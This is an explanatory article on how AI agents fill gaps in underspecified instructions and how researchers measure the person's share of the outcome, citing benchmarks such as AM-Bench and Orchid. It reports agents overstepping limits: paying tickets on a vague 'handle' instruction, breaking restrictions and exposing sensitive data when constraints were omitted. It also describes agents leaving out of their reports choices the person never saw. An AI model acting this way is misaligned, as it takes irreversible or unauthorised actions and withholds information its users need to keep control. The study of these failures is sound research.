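# Underspecified instructions: how delegated AI agents fill the gaps, and how much of the outcome the person determines

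## What an instruction settles and what it leaves open

An instruction is underspecified when, even with the available context, it does not determine which of several outcomes the person wants. People have long given such instructions to assistants, contractors and colleagues, and in the last few years they have begun giving them to AI agents. These are programs, usually built on a large language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to interpret and produce language), that pursue a goal by taking actions such as searching the web, editing files or paying for things. To turn a short request into finished work, an agent has to settle many details the person never mentioned. Most research on how agents settle these details, and on how much of the result the person still determines, dates from 2025 and 2026. Much of it is in preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

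Most people would readily ask a human assistant, "Book me a flight to Lisbon and a hotel for the conference next week." But the request leaves open many questions that whoever carries it out has to settle. Each of these is a decision point, a question that has to be settled to complete the task, whether or not the person giving the instruction has settled it. For example, the assistant has to choose a flight at some price even if the traveller sets no limit.

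| Decision point | Status | Where an answer might come from |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Stated | "Lisbon" |
| Dates | Mostly recoverable from context | The registration e-mail gives the conference days, but not whether to arrive the evening before |
| Departure airport | Recoverable from context | Home address, earlier bookings |
| Price ceiling | Open | Nothing, unless the agent can read an employer's travel policy |
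| Refundability | Open | Nothing |
| Hotel location | Open | The venue's address is easy to find; whether the traveller wants to sleep near it is not |
| Whose card | Open | Nothing, if the agent can use both a personal and a company card |

Suppose only the four open points remained, with two reasonable answers to each. Sixteen different trips would then fit the sentence equally well.

The middle column depends on what the agent can see, so the same fourteen words can be underspecified for one agent and clear to another. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) defines a request as underspecified when the request and its context together are not enough to identify the intended sequence of actions. The paper distinguishes this from linguistic ambiguity, which depends on the words alone. "Next week", spoken on a Sunday, is ambiguous,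 but it isn't underspecified if a calendar entry for the conference shows which week is meant. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar definition using probability. It treats the person's goal as a hidden variable Θ and the request as an observation Q, and calls the request underspecified when Pr(Θ | Q) gives more than one goal a nonzero probability.

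### Goals, context and constraints

Gaps in an instruction can be sorted by the purpose the missing information would have served. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that introduces a set of test tasks for agents, uses three categories. The goal is the intended end state, including what the agent must deliver and what counts as finished. Context covers the particular people, files, sources and operating details needed to get there. Constraints limit how the agent gets there by setting which actions it may take, what needs approval and what it must leave intact.

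The Lisbon request has each kind of gap. Its goal is unclear, since "a flight to Lisbon" is literally one-way but could mean a return trip, and "book" could mean paying now or holding a reservation. If the traveller has registered for two conferences that week, the agent lacks context. And if the company card is only for fares a manager has approved, the request omits a constraint.

Within each category, Huang and colleagues distinguish ambiguous information, which is present but open to more than one reasonable reading, from missing information, which the task needs but the instruction omits. One of their tasks asks for a precise line count of a file. In the ambiguous version the person asks for "a suitable summary", and in the missing version the request identifies the file but doesn't say what to produce. The difference is subtler for a constraint, as in a scheduling task that normally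 forbids the agent to consult certain protected profiles. The ambiguous version forbids only clearly secret material and describes the profile tools as resources for the task, while the missing version drops the prohibition.

An instruction that leaves out information is not necessarily underspecified, since the agent may find the answer elsewhere. The Lisbon sentence omits the departure airport, for example, but the agent can easily recover it. Some gaps are also easier to notice than others. An agent that does not know which conference the traveller means will probably find out when a search turns up two. It gets no such signal about an unstated rule for the company card, because the sentence reads as complete and the payment goes through. This difference matters a good deal in experiments that remove one kind of information at a time.

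### How one request becomes dozens of choices

An agent works in a loop. The language model reads the request and the context, picks a tool (a function it can call, such as a flight search) and fills in the tool's parameters. The tool runs and its output goes back to the model, which then calls another tool, asks the person something or reports that it has finished. The harness is the software that supplies the model's context and tools and runs its actions. The gaps in a request change when developers put the same model into a different harness. If the harness loads the traveller's calendar at the start, the model has the dates before it does anything. Otherwise, it has to ask or guess.

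For the Lisbon request, the agent might first look up the conference and decide whether the traveller should arrive the evening before the opening session. It then searches for flights, deciding whether to include a second airport an hour from home, whether to sort by price or duration, and whether a cheaper fare justifies a stopover. Next it settles the fare class, luggage, seat, name on the ticket and payment. It makes similar choices for the hotel, including the booking site, distance from the venue, minimum rating, breakfast and cancellation terms. Each of these steps is a subgoal that the agent set for itself, and each involves at least one choice.

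Software forces many of these choices. She et al. define a subtask as a unit of work specific enough for a single tool call, and a tool call needs values. A booking function that requires a check-in date, a rate type and a card will not run until each field has a value. Other choices, such as how many search results the agent reads before it stops, never appear in a field.

An agent fills a gap when it settles a decision that the person left open. This differs from plain error, as when a user asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel and it sends him $30 instead, a case given by She et al. The instruction had already settled what to do. In another of their cases, the user tells the agent only to "handle" a request, and the agent takes this as an instruction to pay overdue tickets. It could also have rejected the request or reported back. She et al. count the payment as misaligned because nothing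 in the context favoured that reading over the others. They hold that an action should be traceable to evidence in the request, the tool documentation or the results of earlier steps. An agent that takes a check-in date from the registration e-mail passes this test, but one that picks a non-refundable room because it topped the list does not, since the traveller gave no sign of preferring it to the refundable one.

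### Ask, assume or proceed unaware

When an instruction leaves a decision open, an agent can first look for the answer in the inbox or the calendar. If the answer is not there, the agent has broadly three ways to proceed.

When an instruction leaves a gap, an agent can make a clarification request, which asks the person for information or permission the task needs. Huang and colleagues count only explicit requests of this kind and exclude an agent's checks on its own work. The agent can also fill the gap and tell the person, which makes the choice a stated assumption: "I booked a refundable room in case your dates change." Or it can carry on without noticing that there was anything to decide. Sometimes the agent notices the gap while working but leaves it out of its report. From the confirmation e-mail, the traveller can't tell this agent from one that never noticed the gap.

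Chatbots can also hedge, which agents mostly cannot. Herlihy and colleagues place chatbot replies on a scale that runs from answering directly, to hedging, to asking up to three questions, to interrogating the person with more than three. Asked whether an outfit suits an event, a chatbot can hedge by describing what would suit several dress codes. The person has more to read, but the chatbot has not had to assume one dress code. An agent told to book a hotel has to pay for a particular room. It can limit the commitment by choosing a refundable rate, but if it returns a shortlist instead, it has not done the task.

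A default is the choice an agent tends to make when the instruction doesn't specify one, such as taking the cheapest fare. Defaults become visible over many runs. A default may hardly matter on one trip, but everyone who uses the same agent and doesn't mention fares will tend to get the same choice.

An agent filling a gap can also go beyond what the person allowed. An action is out of scope if it affects something the person did not authorize the agent to touch, or if it is broader than they authorized. The traveller's request for two bookings lets the agent choose between two hotels, but not cancel a dinner reservation at home because it clashes with the Lisbon flight.

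Many experiments on clarifying questions replace the human with a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions. This is cheap and repeatable, but a simulated user usually starts with a full description of the desired outcome, which real people often don't have.

### Why people leave things out

In 2024 Herlihy and colleagues sampled 600 English-language requests from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and had a language model classify them. More than 23% lacked at least one fact without which a good answer was difficult. One person asked for places to park near 72nd Street without naming the city. Because these were chat messages and a model classified them, the figure is weak evidence of how often people give agents underspecified tasks, but it does suggest that vague requests are common.

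People leave instructions incomplete partly to save effort. Clark and Brennan (1991) argue in *Grounding in Communication* that people in conversation try to minimize the work both sides do together, from the start of an utterance until both accept that the listener has understood it. Speakers are often short of time or don't know enough about the listener to phrase a request perfectly, so it takes less effort to say something incomplete and let the listener help finish it. A speaker who cannot recall a name, for example, says "what's his name". This works because the listener can look puzzled or repeat the unclear word, and the speaker can clarify immediately. Someone who gives an agent a similarly short instruction and then closes the laptop for an hour loses most of the chance to clarify it.

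Leaving things out is also efficient in an information-theoretic sense. *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* (Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson, 2011) shows this with Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If P(m) is the probability that a speaker means m, the listener's uncertainty is H[M] = −Σ P(m) log P(m). Once the listener knows the context C, the average uncertainty is H[M|C], which is smaller than H[M] whenever context is informative about meaning. An efficient message supplies only the information that context doesn't, so it will look ambiguous out of context.

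Suppose the traveller could use either of two departure airports. A stranger who thinks both equally likely faces one bit of uncertainty. An assistant who knows that 19 of the last 20 trips left from the same airport faces about 0.29 bits, so naming it each time would be mostly unnecessary. But Piantadosi and colleagues say explicitly that their argument requires speaker and listener to have similar models of language and the world, and the same ability to use context. An agent in its first week with a new user may well not meet these conditions. A traveller who talks to it as if it were the old assistant will leave out things it cannot infer.

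People often don't know what they want, though explanations based on effort and efficiency assume that they do and just don't spell it out. Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) draws on long taped interviews with specialist librarians to describe how a need turns into a question. It starts as a vague dissatisfaction that the person probably cannot put into words (the visceral need). It becomes a rambling description of something unclear (the conscious need), then a rational statement of the question (the formalized need). Finally, the person recasts the question to fit what the library's files can deliver. The librarian usually hears this "compromised" need, so a good one works backwards from it. The Lisbon request may also be a compromised need. Perhaps the traveller really wants two good evenings with colleagues from other countries, and has asked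 for a flight and a hotel because those can be booked.

Belkin, Oddy and Brooks (1982) went further in *ASK for Information Retrieval*, arguing that a search begins with an "anomalous state of knowledge". People recognize that what they know is inadequate for some problem, and for that reason they generally cannot specify what would fix it. Of the 35 people in their design study, only two had needs that seemed to suit the usual method of matching documents to a query. Both works concern people looking for information, and Taylor noted that no quantitative data on the process existed, so they apply only loosely to delegated tasks. A business traveller knows more about a trip than a chemist knows about papers she has not read. Still, someone who has never been to Lisbon may have no view on where to stay until they see how far the venue is from the old town. A clarification request can only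 get an answer the person already has. Preference elicitation is broader and uses questions, examples or choices to draw out what a person wants, including wants they have not yet formed.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists and legal scholars have studied the same difficulty for decades under the heading of incomplete contracts. In theory, a principal (the person who wants something done) could give a human agent a complete contingent contract, which fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, review why nobody writes one. People cannot foresee every circumstance, thinking through and drafting the extra terms costs more than it is worth, and some conditions are impossible to describe clearly or to verify afterwards. Even a contract to "deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday" for $200 does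 not cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas are rotten.

Some gaps are deliberate. When the parties expect better information, they may prefer to settle a term later. A traveller who doesn't know what flights to Lisbon cost this month has good reason not to set a maximum price, provided that someone reports the fares back.

Human delegation works anyway because contracts have implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare a robot rewarded only for moving boxes across a room with a worker whose contract pays only for moving boxes. When a vase appears in the way, the robot ignores it and knocks it over, while the worker walks around it even though the contract has no term about vases. Courts, custom, embarrassment and the prospect of losing the job supply the missing term, in ways both parties can predict beforehand.

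Their paper is about reward functions, the numerical scores that steer an AI system's training, and it predates the language-model agents that people now instruct in ordinary sentences. These agents have learned from a lot of human writing and are much more likely than the box-moving robot to know that vases matter. But knowing the general norm isn't always enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the right answer changes if the boxes hold urgent medical equipment, or if the vase is sacred. Many other decisions have no norm to guide them. An agent can tell from convention that it shouldn't book the presidential suite, but not whether this traveller would rather have a quiet room or a short walk.

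### For and against gap-filling

On one view, an agent that fills these gaps well is a good assistant, and delegation is working as it should. In *Agentic Web*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2025) describe a user who asks for a flight to New York next weekend "within my budget". The agent searches, compares, refines the options according to the user's preferences and books, with no further involvement from the user. The paper presents this as relief from routine work. That is a fair point, because someone who had to answer every question in the Lisbon example would have done most of the booking themselves. Answering questions takes attention, and Herlihy and colleagues call it irrational for a user to engage with a chatbot that asks without limit.

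But the New York request includes the phrase "within my budget" without giving the amount, so the agent must either have that number or guess it. She and her colleagues worry most about guesses that the agent acts on irreversibly, such as by spending money or sending an e-mail.

Another worry is who decides. When a contract doesn't cover a situation, someone needs the authority to decide what happens next. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow from economics a distinction between formal authority, the right to have one's preferred choice carried out, and real authority, the capacity to bring it about in practice. The Lisbon traveller keeps all the formal authority and can reject any hotel. But if the agent sends only a confirmation, without mentioning that a refundable room ten minutes nearer the venue cost €15 more, the agent has exercised the real authority over that choice. And if the traveller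 would have formed a preference only on seeing the two rooms side by side, the agent hasn't even overridden an existing wish.

How much people should mind an agent filling a gap depends on the decision. Few would mind an agent picking their seat, but most would want to know which card it used. The disagreement is about the cases in between, including how often the agent's choice matches the one the person would have made, how serious a mismatch is, and whether the person ever finds out that there was a choice.

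## Measuring how much of an outcome the person determined

It is hard to judge how much an agent decided without measuring how much the person decided. There are at least three ways to measure the person's share. One is to measure how much easier the result is to predict after seeing the prompt. Another is to repeat the same instruction many times and see how much the results vary. The simplest is to count the decision points that the person settled. The first method comes from research on AI-assisted writing and the second from research on code generation, so both need some adapting before they apply to an agent that books a trip.

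### How far the prompt predicts the result

Universities and copyright offices increasingly have to judge texts that a person and a model wrote together. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) propose scoring such texts by how much of the information in them came from the person. The preprint later appeared at ACL, a computational linguistics conference.

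The score is based on self-information, which measures how surprising an outcome is. If a model produces the output y with probability p(y), its self-information is I(y) = −log p(y). With logarithms to base 2, an outcome with probability 1/2 has one bit of self-information, and an outcome with probability 1/8 has three. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each, so the self-information of a whole text is the sum of the self-information of its tokens.

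To compute the score, one runs the model over the finished text twice, once without the person's prompt x and once with it. The run with the prompt gives the conditional self-information, I(y|x) = −log p(y|x), which is the surprise that remains after the model has read the prompt. The drop between the two is the mutual information, I(x;y) = I(y) − I(y|x). The person's share is that drop as a fraction of the total:

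share = I(x;y) / I(y) = 1 − I(y|x) / I(y)

If an itinerary takes 400 bits to predict without the traveller's prompt and 300 bits with it, the prompt accounts for 100 of the 400 bits, so the traveller's share is 25%. The same arithmetic works for a single choice. If an agent is equally likely to book any of eight Lisbon hotels, predicting its choice takes three bits. If adding "near the venue" to the prompt leaves two equally likely hotels, predicting the choice takes only one bit. The prompt has supplied two of the three bits, so the traveller's share of the hotel choice is two thirds.

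Xie and colleagues tested the score on 2,000 each of paper abstracts, news articles, patent abstracts and poems. They had models write new versions from prompts that gave progressively less information: the full text with a request to polish it, a summary, a title, and (except for poems) a subject of a few words. The score fell at each step for every type of writing. In a sample of real chatbot conversations, requests to edit a text also generally scored higher than requests to write one.

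They also asked three annotators to pick the text with more human contribution in each of 1,500 pairs. The majority verdict matched the score for 95.93% of pairs, but the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, which excluded the hard cases. The instructions also defined human contribution as the information in the human input relative to the information in the output. The result therefore shows that people can estimate this ratio by eye, but it is much weaker evidence that the ratio captures what people would otherwise mean by contribution.

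Some of the score's behaviour makes sense for measuring authorship of text but less sense for delegated work. When Xie and colleagues kept the title fixed and asked for longer texts, the score fell because the model had supplied more of the words. It also fell when they kept the prompts the same and raised the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are. An agent might book the same trip twice from the same request, reporting once in a single line and once in a two-page itinerary. If the score were applied to the reports, the traveller's share would be smaller for the second trip, though they had settled the same things about both.

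It is also unclear what to count as x when an agent does the work. A chatbot's prompt is mostly what the user typed, but an agent's context also contains its developer's instructions, the traveller's calendar, an employer's travel policy and the text of hotel websites. If all of that counts as human input, a hotel's advertising copy increases the share of the outcome attributed to the traveller.

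### Random strings and machine-written prompts

In the preprint *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* (October 2026), Amin, Lu and Yin dispute the premise that the information in a prompt is the person's contribution. They asked models to write a news article from a title and to include eight random identifiers unrelated to the story, such as "PX-7A9-A11".

On a subset of 30 articles written by Llama-3.1-8B, adding the identifiers to a title-only request raised its score by 20 points out of 100, while replacing the title with a summary of the article's key ideas raised it by 17. So under this score, a person contributes more by pasting in eight meaningless strings than by summarizing the article.

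These were different articles, so the researchers also ran a test in which the text stayed the same. They took a finished article, added a line listing the identifiers, and scored it with and without the identifiers in the scoring model's prompt. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average score was 0.68 with them and 0.17 without. Across seven models and 300 news items, including the identifiers in the prompt raised the average score by 0.32 to 0.51, depending on the model, and raised the score of all 2,100 documents.

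A further comparison used articles in which the models themselves had included the identifiers. Those written by one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, averaged 85% human when the scoring model had the full prompt, and 15% when it had only the title request without the identifiers. This could easily happen in practice, since a company that runs a model may log the whole prompt while a teacher or auditor sees only the part the user typed, and the two would reach opposite conclusions about the same article.

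Amin and colleagues show that the score for a whole text is an average of the scores for its parts, weighted by each part's share of the total surprise. Random strings are very hard to predict without the prompt and very easy to predict with it, so they get a large weight and score close to 100%. In the paper's example, an article body has 400 units of surprise and scores 0.40, while a list of identifiers has 100 units and scores 0.95. The combined score is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.51, so adding the list raises the score even though the article hasn't changed.

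Delegated tasks often contain many strings like this, even when nobody is trying to cheat. A nine-digit passport number carries about 30 bits for a model that hasn't seen it, and a 16-digit frequent-flyer number about 53. If both are added to the 400-bit itinerary above and the model copies them perfectly from the prompt, the total rises to 483 bits. The unexplained part stays at 300 bits, so the traveller's share rises from 25% to 38%. By comparison, the choice between a refundable and a non-refundable room carries only one bit if the two are equally likely.

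Amin and colleagues' other objection would hold even if the problem with random strings were fixed. Suppose a person develops a set of claims and asks a model to polish them. Someone else has a model produce the same claims, then pastes them into a second model with the same request. The recorded prompt and final text are identical, so any method that uses only these must give both people the same score. If their true contributions are 60% and zero, the guess with the smallest worst-case error is 30%, which is 30 points wrong for both. This is a mathematical bound, not an experimental finding, and a method could still be accurate on average if one kind of history were much more common than the other. But a better language model can't remove the bound. That requires evidence of how the person arrived at the prompt, such as revision histories or authenticated logs.

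Xie and colleagues, who proposed the score, had already cautioned that it measures only informational contribution, which should not be equated with creativity or authorship. The random strings are also arguably information the person supplied. Amin and colleagues accept that identifiers count by definition if contribution means every bit in the prompt, and that in a laboratory protocol an identifier may well be what matters. They also found that adding identifiers did not raise the score of a complete human draft, because it was already high, and that requiring a couple of specific words in the article raised the score by only about three points. Their tests covered news and scientific abstracts, and each model scored its own output.

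I think the defence succeeds for a narrow claim but fails for the one most readers care about. The score measures how much a particular context helps a particular model predict a particular text. This doesn't show whether the person chose what is in that context, or whether those contents affected anything the person cares about.

### What changes from run to run

Another approach is to examine the results rather than the information content of the prompt. If someone gives an agent the same instruction many times and the results differ, something other than the instruction must have caused the differences.

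The most systematic evidence comes from code, where running two programs on the same inputs shows whether they behave alike. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark called Orchid from 1,304 Python programming tasks. A language model wrote four ambiguous versions of each task, and experts checked the 1,312 versions from the two core sets of tasks. One version asks for "the product of the digits" of a number without saying whether to include all the digits or only the odd ones. For 3526, the first reading gives 180 and the second gives 15.

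The researchers had each model write five programs per task and recorded which tests each program passed. They define the conflict rate as the proportion of pairs of programs whose results differ on at least one test. Five programs make ten pairs, so if four programs have the same results and one differs, the conflict rate is 40%.

| Programs compared | Clear requirement | Ambiguous requirement |
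|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with itself, HumanEval tasks | 14.09% | 28.29% |
| Five models pooled, HumanEval tasks | 30.60% | 36.45% |
| GPT-4 with itself, BigCodeBench tasks | 22.80% | 31.42% |
| Five models pooled, BigCodeBench tasks | 51.04% | 57.28% |

The original tasks came from two existing benchmarks, HumanEval and BigCodeBench. The pooled rows cover all the programs from five models. Some of the pairs are therefore programs by the same model, so these rows probably understate the disagreement between models.

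Orchid's figures for how often programs differ, 28% within one model and 57% between models, are percentages of pairs of programs and come from different sets of tasks. On one set, the figures are 28% within one model and 36% between models. On the other, they are 31% and 57%. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (Mitsui, 2026), a preprint on recording the choices that a requirement leaves open, incorrectly cites the 28% and 57% as percentages of inputs.

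The left-hand column shows that even with a clear requirement, about half of the pooled pairs on the BigCodeBench tasks differed. Ambiguity added only about six points. Much of the disagreement therefore has causes other than gaps in the instruction, such as bugs in some of the programs. Using agreement between models to measure the person's share would imply that someone who specified everything clearly determined about half of the outcome.

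The conflict rate can also miss differences between programs. It compares which tests each program passed, so two programs that fail the same tests in different ways count as agreeing. CodeLlama, the weakest model in the study, solved only 6% of the clear BigCodeBench tasks on a single attempt, and its conflict rate there fell slightly when the requirements became ambiguous. The models in Orchid date from 2023 to early 2025. Newer ones may make fewer mistakes, which would make the effect of ambiguity easier to isolate.

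### When every run agrees

Even if variation between runs is a sign that the instruction left something open, Richter and Papadakis found in tests that agreement between runs often doesn't mean the instruction was fully specified (*Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, preprint, July 2026).

One of their examples is a task from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, which asks for the largest value in a list that mixes whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, whether whole or decimal, but the task's tests show that the developer wanted the largest whole number. Because the model's answers were consistent, comparing them would not have revealed the other reading.

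Richter and Papadakis use the term semantic collapse for cases where repeated samples all follow the same interpretation of an instruction that allows several. The collapse is benign if that interpretation is the intended one and detrimental if it isn't. To measure it, they used versions of 378 MBPP tasks that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. They sampled up to ten programs per task from each of three models, ran them on the benchmark's test inputs and checked whether they all behaved identically.

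With ten samples, between 50.3% and 73.0% of the flawed tasks produced only one behaviour, depending on the model and the type of flaw. Even when the instructions were contradictory, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced only one behaviour for 64.6% of tasks. Detrimental collapse affected between 23% and 55% of the flawed tasks, compared with 10–11% of the originals.

This is compatible with Orchid. In Richter and Papadakis's comparison, flawed instructions made results about 2.8 times as varied on average. But on many individual tasks, the results did not vary, and a person delegating one task has only that task to judge from.

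Removing information barely changed the rate of detrimental collapse on LiveCodeBench, a set of competition problems where it was already common. The HumanEval and LiveCodeBench tasks include example inputs and outputs, which partly made up for the missing wording. All the evidence comes from Python exercises with deliberately introduced flaws, where "correct" means passing the benchmark's tests. In everyday delegation there may be no such hidden answer, because the person hasn't formed a preference yet.

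Part of the problem is that a few matching samples don't show that other behaviour is rare. If ten independent samples all agree, the formula in the paper gives 95% confidence only that a different result would appear in fewer than about 26% of runs. Getting that below 1% would take about 300 samples per task, which few people would pay for when delegating something like a hotel booking. Richter and Papadakis estimate that sampling at this rate would cost over $391 for the 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

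The main difficulty, which more samples don't remove, is that an agent can be consistent without the person having determined the outcome. Suppose an agent books a non-refundable room in all 300 runs. The bookings would look the same whether the traveller asked for such a room or said nothing and the agent chose the cheapest rate by default. Consistency depends on the agent and its settings as well as the instruction, so lowering the temperature will usually make an agent more consistent even though the person has decided nothing more.

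Agreement between different models is only somewhat better evidence. Xie and colleagues suggest that language models have similar output distributions because they learn much the same general knowledge in training. If so, several models may share a default. Later audits of which tools agents choose when nobody names one provide some evidence of how common shared defaults are.

Changing the instruction would distinguish the two cases. If the traveller adds "refundable" and the booking changes, the instruction can affect that choice. If they delete a phrase and nothing changes, the phrase had little effect. Comparing instructions in this way tests sensitivity, whereas repeating one instruction only shows how much the agent varies by itself. Experiments that remove information from a request make this comparison directly, as does work that traces an agent's search terms back to the user's query.

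Even a perfect match between the result and the person's wishes would not show that the person determined the result. If an agent always books economy class, someone who wants economy gets the right seat, but they would have got the same seat if they had wanted business class and forgotten to say so.

### Counting decisions

The most direct measure is to list the decision points in a task and count how many the person settled. The Lisbon request had seven decision points and the traveller stated only the destination, so the share is one in seven, or 14%. The agent can mostly recover the dates and the departure airport from context, and counting those as well raises the share to three in seven, or 43%.

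Either answer is defensible. The traveller chose to attend the conference, and the registration e-mail records that choice, but an earlier booking records what they did on another trip, perhaps for reasons that no longer apply.

The denominator is even less stable. Tasks don't come with a list of decision points, so someone has to draw one up, and could also have included the seat, the luggage allowance, breakfast, the booking site and the minimum hotel rating. If the list has twelve points, the traveller's three make up 25% of it, even though the instruction and the trip are the same.

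Mitsui had a language model review ten small programming requirements for ambiguities, three times each. Each requirement had one deliberately inserted open point. Every review found the inserted point, but the reviews listed a median of seven points each, and only 17.3% of the points listed concerned the inserted one. Some of the others may also have been real choices, but a count that includes them all will depend heavily on how thorough the reviewer is.

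Raw counts also treat every decision as equally important. In the example below, two travellers each settle three of the same six decisions. The euro amounts are invented and represent the traveller's loss from a wrong choice, in money or annoyance.

| Decision point | Cost of a wrong choice | Settled by Ana | Settled by Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ceiling | €200 | | Yes |
| Refundability | €150 | | Yes |
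| Whose card | €90 | | Yes |
| Hotel location | €40 | Yes | |
| Breakfast | €15 | Yes | |
| Seat | €5 | Yes | |

Ana and Ben have each settled half of their decisions. Weighted by cost, Ana has settled 12% (€60 of €500) and Ben 88% (€440). Most people would say that Ben has kept control of his trip and Ana has not, but counting decisions gives them both the same score.

Weights are hard to set because only the traveller can say how much a bad hotel location would bother them, and they may not know yet. Decisions also depend on one another. A price ceiling of €120 might leave only one flight, which would settle the airline, the departure time and the stopover. Ben would then have determined far more than three points. A loose ceiling of €2,000 would formally settle the same point but determine almost nothing.

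The measured share also depends on what counts as the person's decision. Someone who writes "you pick the hotel" has decided that they don't mind which hotel they get. Someone who approves a finished itinerary has technically accepted every choice in it, including any they didn't notice. Counting both as the person's decisions would push their share of the outcome towards 100% whenever they click "confirm". A count is more informative if it separates points the person specified, points they knowingly delegated, and points they never knew were open.

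### Where the measures disagree

Counting decisions and measuring information give the same share for the Lisbon request if the sixteen trips that fit it are equally likely. Those trips amount to four bits, one for each open point. A traveller who settles one point leaves eight trips, or three bits, so the traveller's share is 25% by either method. The two methods can give different shares when the options are not equally likely.

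Suppose an agent books a refundable room 95% of the time when the traveller states no preference. A traveller who writes "refundable" removes about 0.07 bits of uncertainty, while one who writes "non-refundable" removes about 4.3, some 60 times as much. The first traveller would also score low on a sensitivity test, because deleting "refundable" would hardly change the booking. Yet both travellers decided the same question, and both could fairly complain if the agent ignored them.

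A prompt can also predict and change an outcome that the person did little to decide. For example, a traveller might mention in passing that the trip falls on their birthday, and the agent might book a more expensive hotel. The remark made the booking more predictable and changed the result, but the traveller never decided to spend more. Or the traveller might paste in a detailed itinerary that another chatbot wrote, without reading it. The prompt predicts the trip almost perfectly, and changing the itinerary would change the trip, but the traveller has exercised very little judgement over either.

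The information score measures predictability, tests that vary the instruction measure sensitivity, and decision counts measure who had authority over each point. None of them is enough on its own to measure human influence. For a delegated task, the most useful evidence would probably combine a list of the decisions that matter to the person, a record of who settled each one, and a test of whether the result would have changed if the person had asked for something else.

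## What happens when information is removed from an instruction

Since 2025, researchers have turned the sensitivity test into a standard experiment. They start with an instruction that specifies everything the task needs, then delete only one kind of information or make it vague. An agent carries out both versions, and the researchers score both results against the complete instruction. For example, if the complete Lisbon request asks for a refundable room, an agent given the request without the word "refundable" still fails by booking a non-refundable one.

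Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, write the effect as

Δ = E[S(a(q′); q) − S(a(q); q)]

where q is the complete query, q′ is the same query with something removed, a(·) is the agent's answer and S(·; q) is the answer's score against q. E is the average over all the queries that contained that kind of information. The second term matters because agents also fail at complete instructions, as the Orchid results showed. Subtracting the score on the complete version removes failures that have nothing to do with the gap.

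The design assumes that the complete instruction records what the person wanted all along, and that the shortened version differs from it only in the information the researchers meant to remove. Several other benchmarks use the same approach, including UnderSpecBench, which covers wrong targets and over-broad actions, and LHAW and Ambig-SWE, which let agents ask a user questions.

### Removing goals, context or constraints

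For AM-Bench, Huang and colleagues adapted 48 tasks from two existing benchmarks, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and Harness-Bench. The tasks include setting permissions on a shared directory, transcribing audio and finding a time for a customer meeting. Each task has seven versions, one with a complete instruction and six in which the goal, the context or the constraints are either ambiguous or missing. They ran every version three times with each combination of five models (DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.3) and four harnesses (Codex, NanoBot, NullClaw and OpenClaw), for a total of 20,160 runs, each limited to 300 seconds.

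The agent has a set of tools for each task. Some are necessary, others are distractors that serve a different goal or read the wrong source, and a few open protected information. An automatic evaluator counts a run as complete if it produced the required output or final state and the agent took the required steps along the way. It counts a run as compliant if the agent broke none of the restrictions in the complete instruction, including any left out of the version the agent received. A run succeeds only if it is both complete and compliant.

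| Instruction | Completion | Compliance | Success | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | 106,900 |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 126,700 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 119,500 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 181,100 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 166,000 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 125,900 |
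| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 138,100 |

When the goal was missing, success fell from 76.5% to 12.5%, but the agents rarely did anything forbidden. In 80.0% of these runs, the agent broke no rule but didn't finish. This is hardly surprising, since removing the goal could leave an instruction with no request in it, as it did in the line-counting task.

The agents achieved less when the context was ambiguous. They also used about 69% more tokens than with complete instructions, probably because they had to find and compare several possible sources. Huang and colleagues looked more closely at one pairing, GLM-5.3 in the Codex harness. It called a tool that led to an irrelevant source in 75.3% of the ambiguous-context runs, compared with 1.2% of the runs with complete instructions.

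The constraint results are the most worrying for anyone who judges an agent by whether it finishes the task. When the constraints were missing, agents completed the task in 77.5% of runs, slightly more than with complete instructions, but broke a restriction in every one of those runs. In another 17.8% of runs, the agent broke a restriction and didn't finish. The same pairing of GLM-5.3 and Codex exposed sensitive data in 95.0% of runs with the constraints missing and in 0.7% of runs with the complete instruction. When the person wrote the restriction down, the agents nearly always followed it, so writing it down determined that part of the outcome.

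Success was lower when information was missing than when it was ambiguous in all three categories. Missing information also made success less repeatable. With complete instructions, a given model and harness succeeded in all three attempts at a task 67.0% of the time. With the goal missing, all three attempts succeeded 3.4% of the time and at least one succeeded 23.8% of the time. One good result from a vague instruction is therefore little reason to expect another.

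Models that did well on complete instructions also didn't necessarily do well on weaker ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest success rate of the five models when the instruction was complete, at about 84%, but averaged only 17.0% across the six weaker conditions. DeepSeek V4 Flash succeeded about 82% of the time on complete instructions and averaged 24.8% on the weaker ones, the highest average of the five. The effect of the harness depended on the model. Moving DeepSeek V4 Pro from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised its average success on the weaker instructions by 8.6 points, while the same move lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1 points. These rankings need some caution because the scoring can favor models that guess. An agent that stops when it doesn't know what to do gets the same score as one that finishes the wrong job, and an agent that continues anyway will sometimes guess right.

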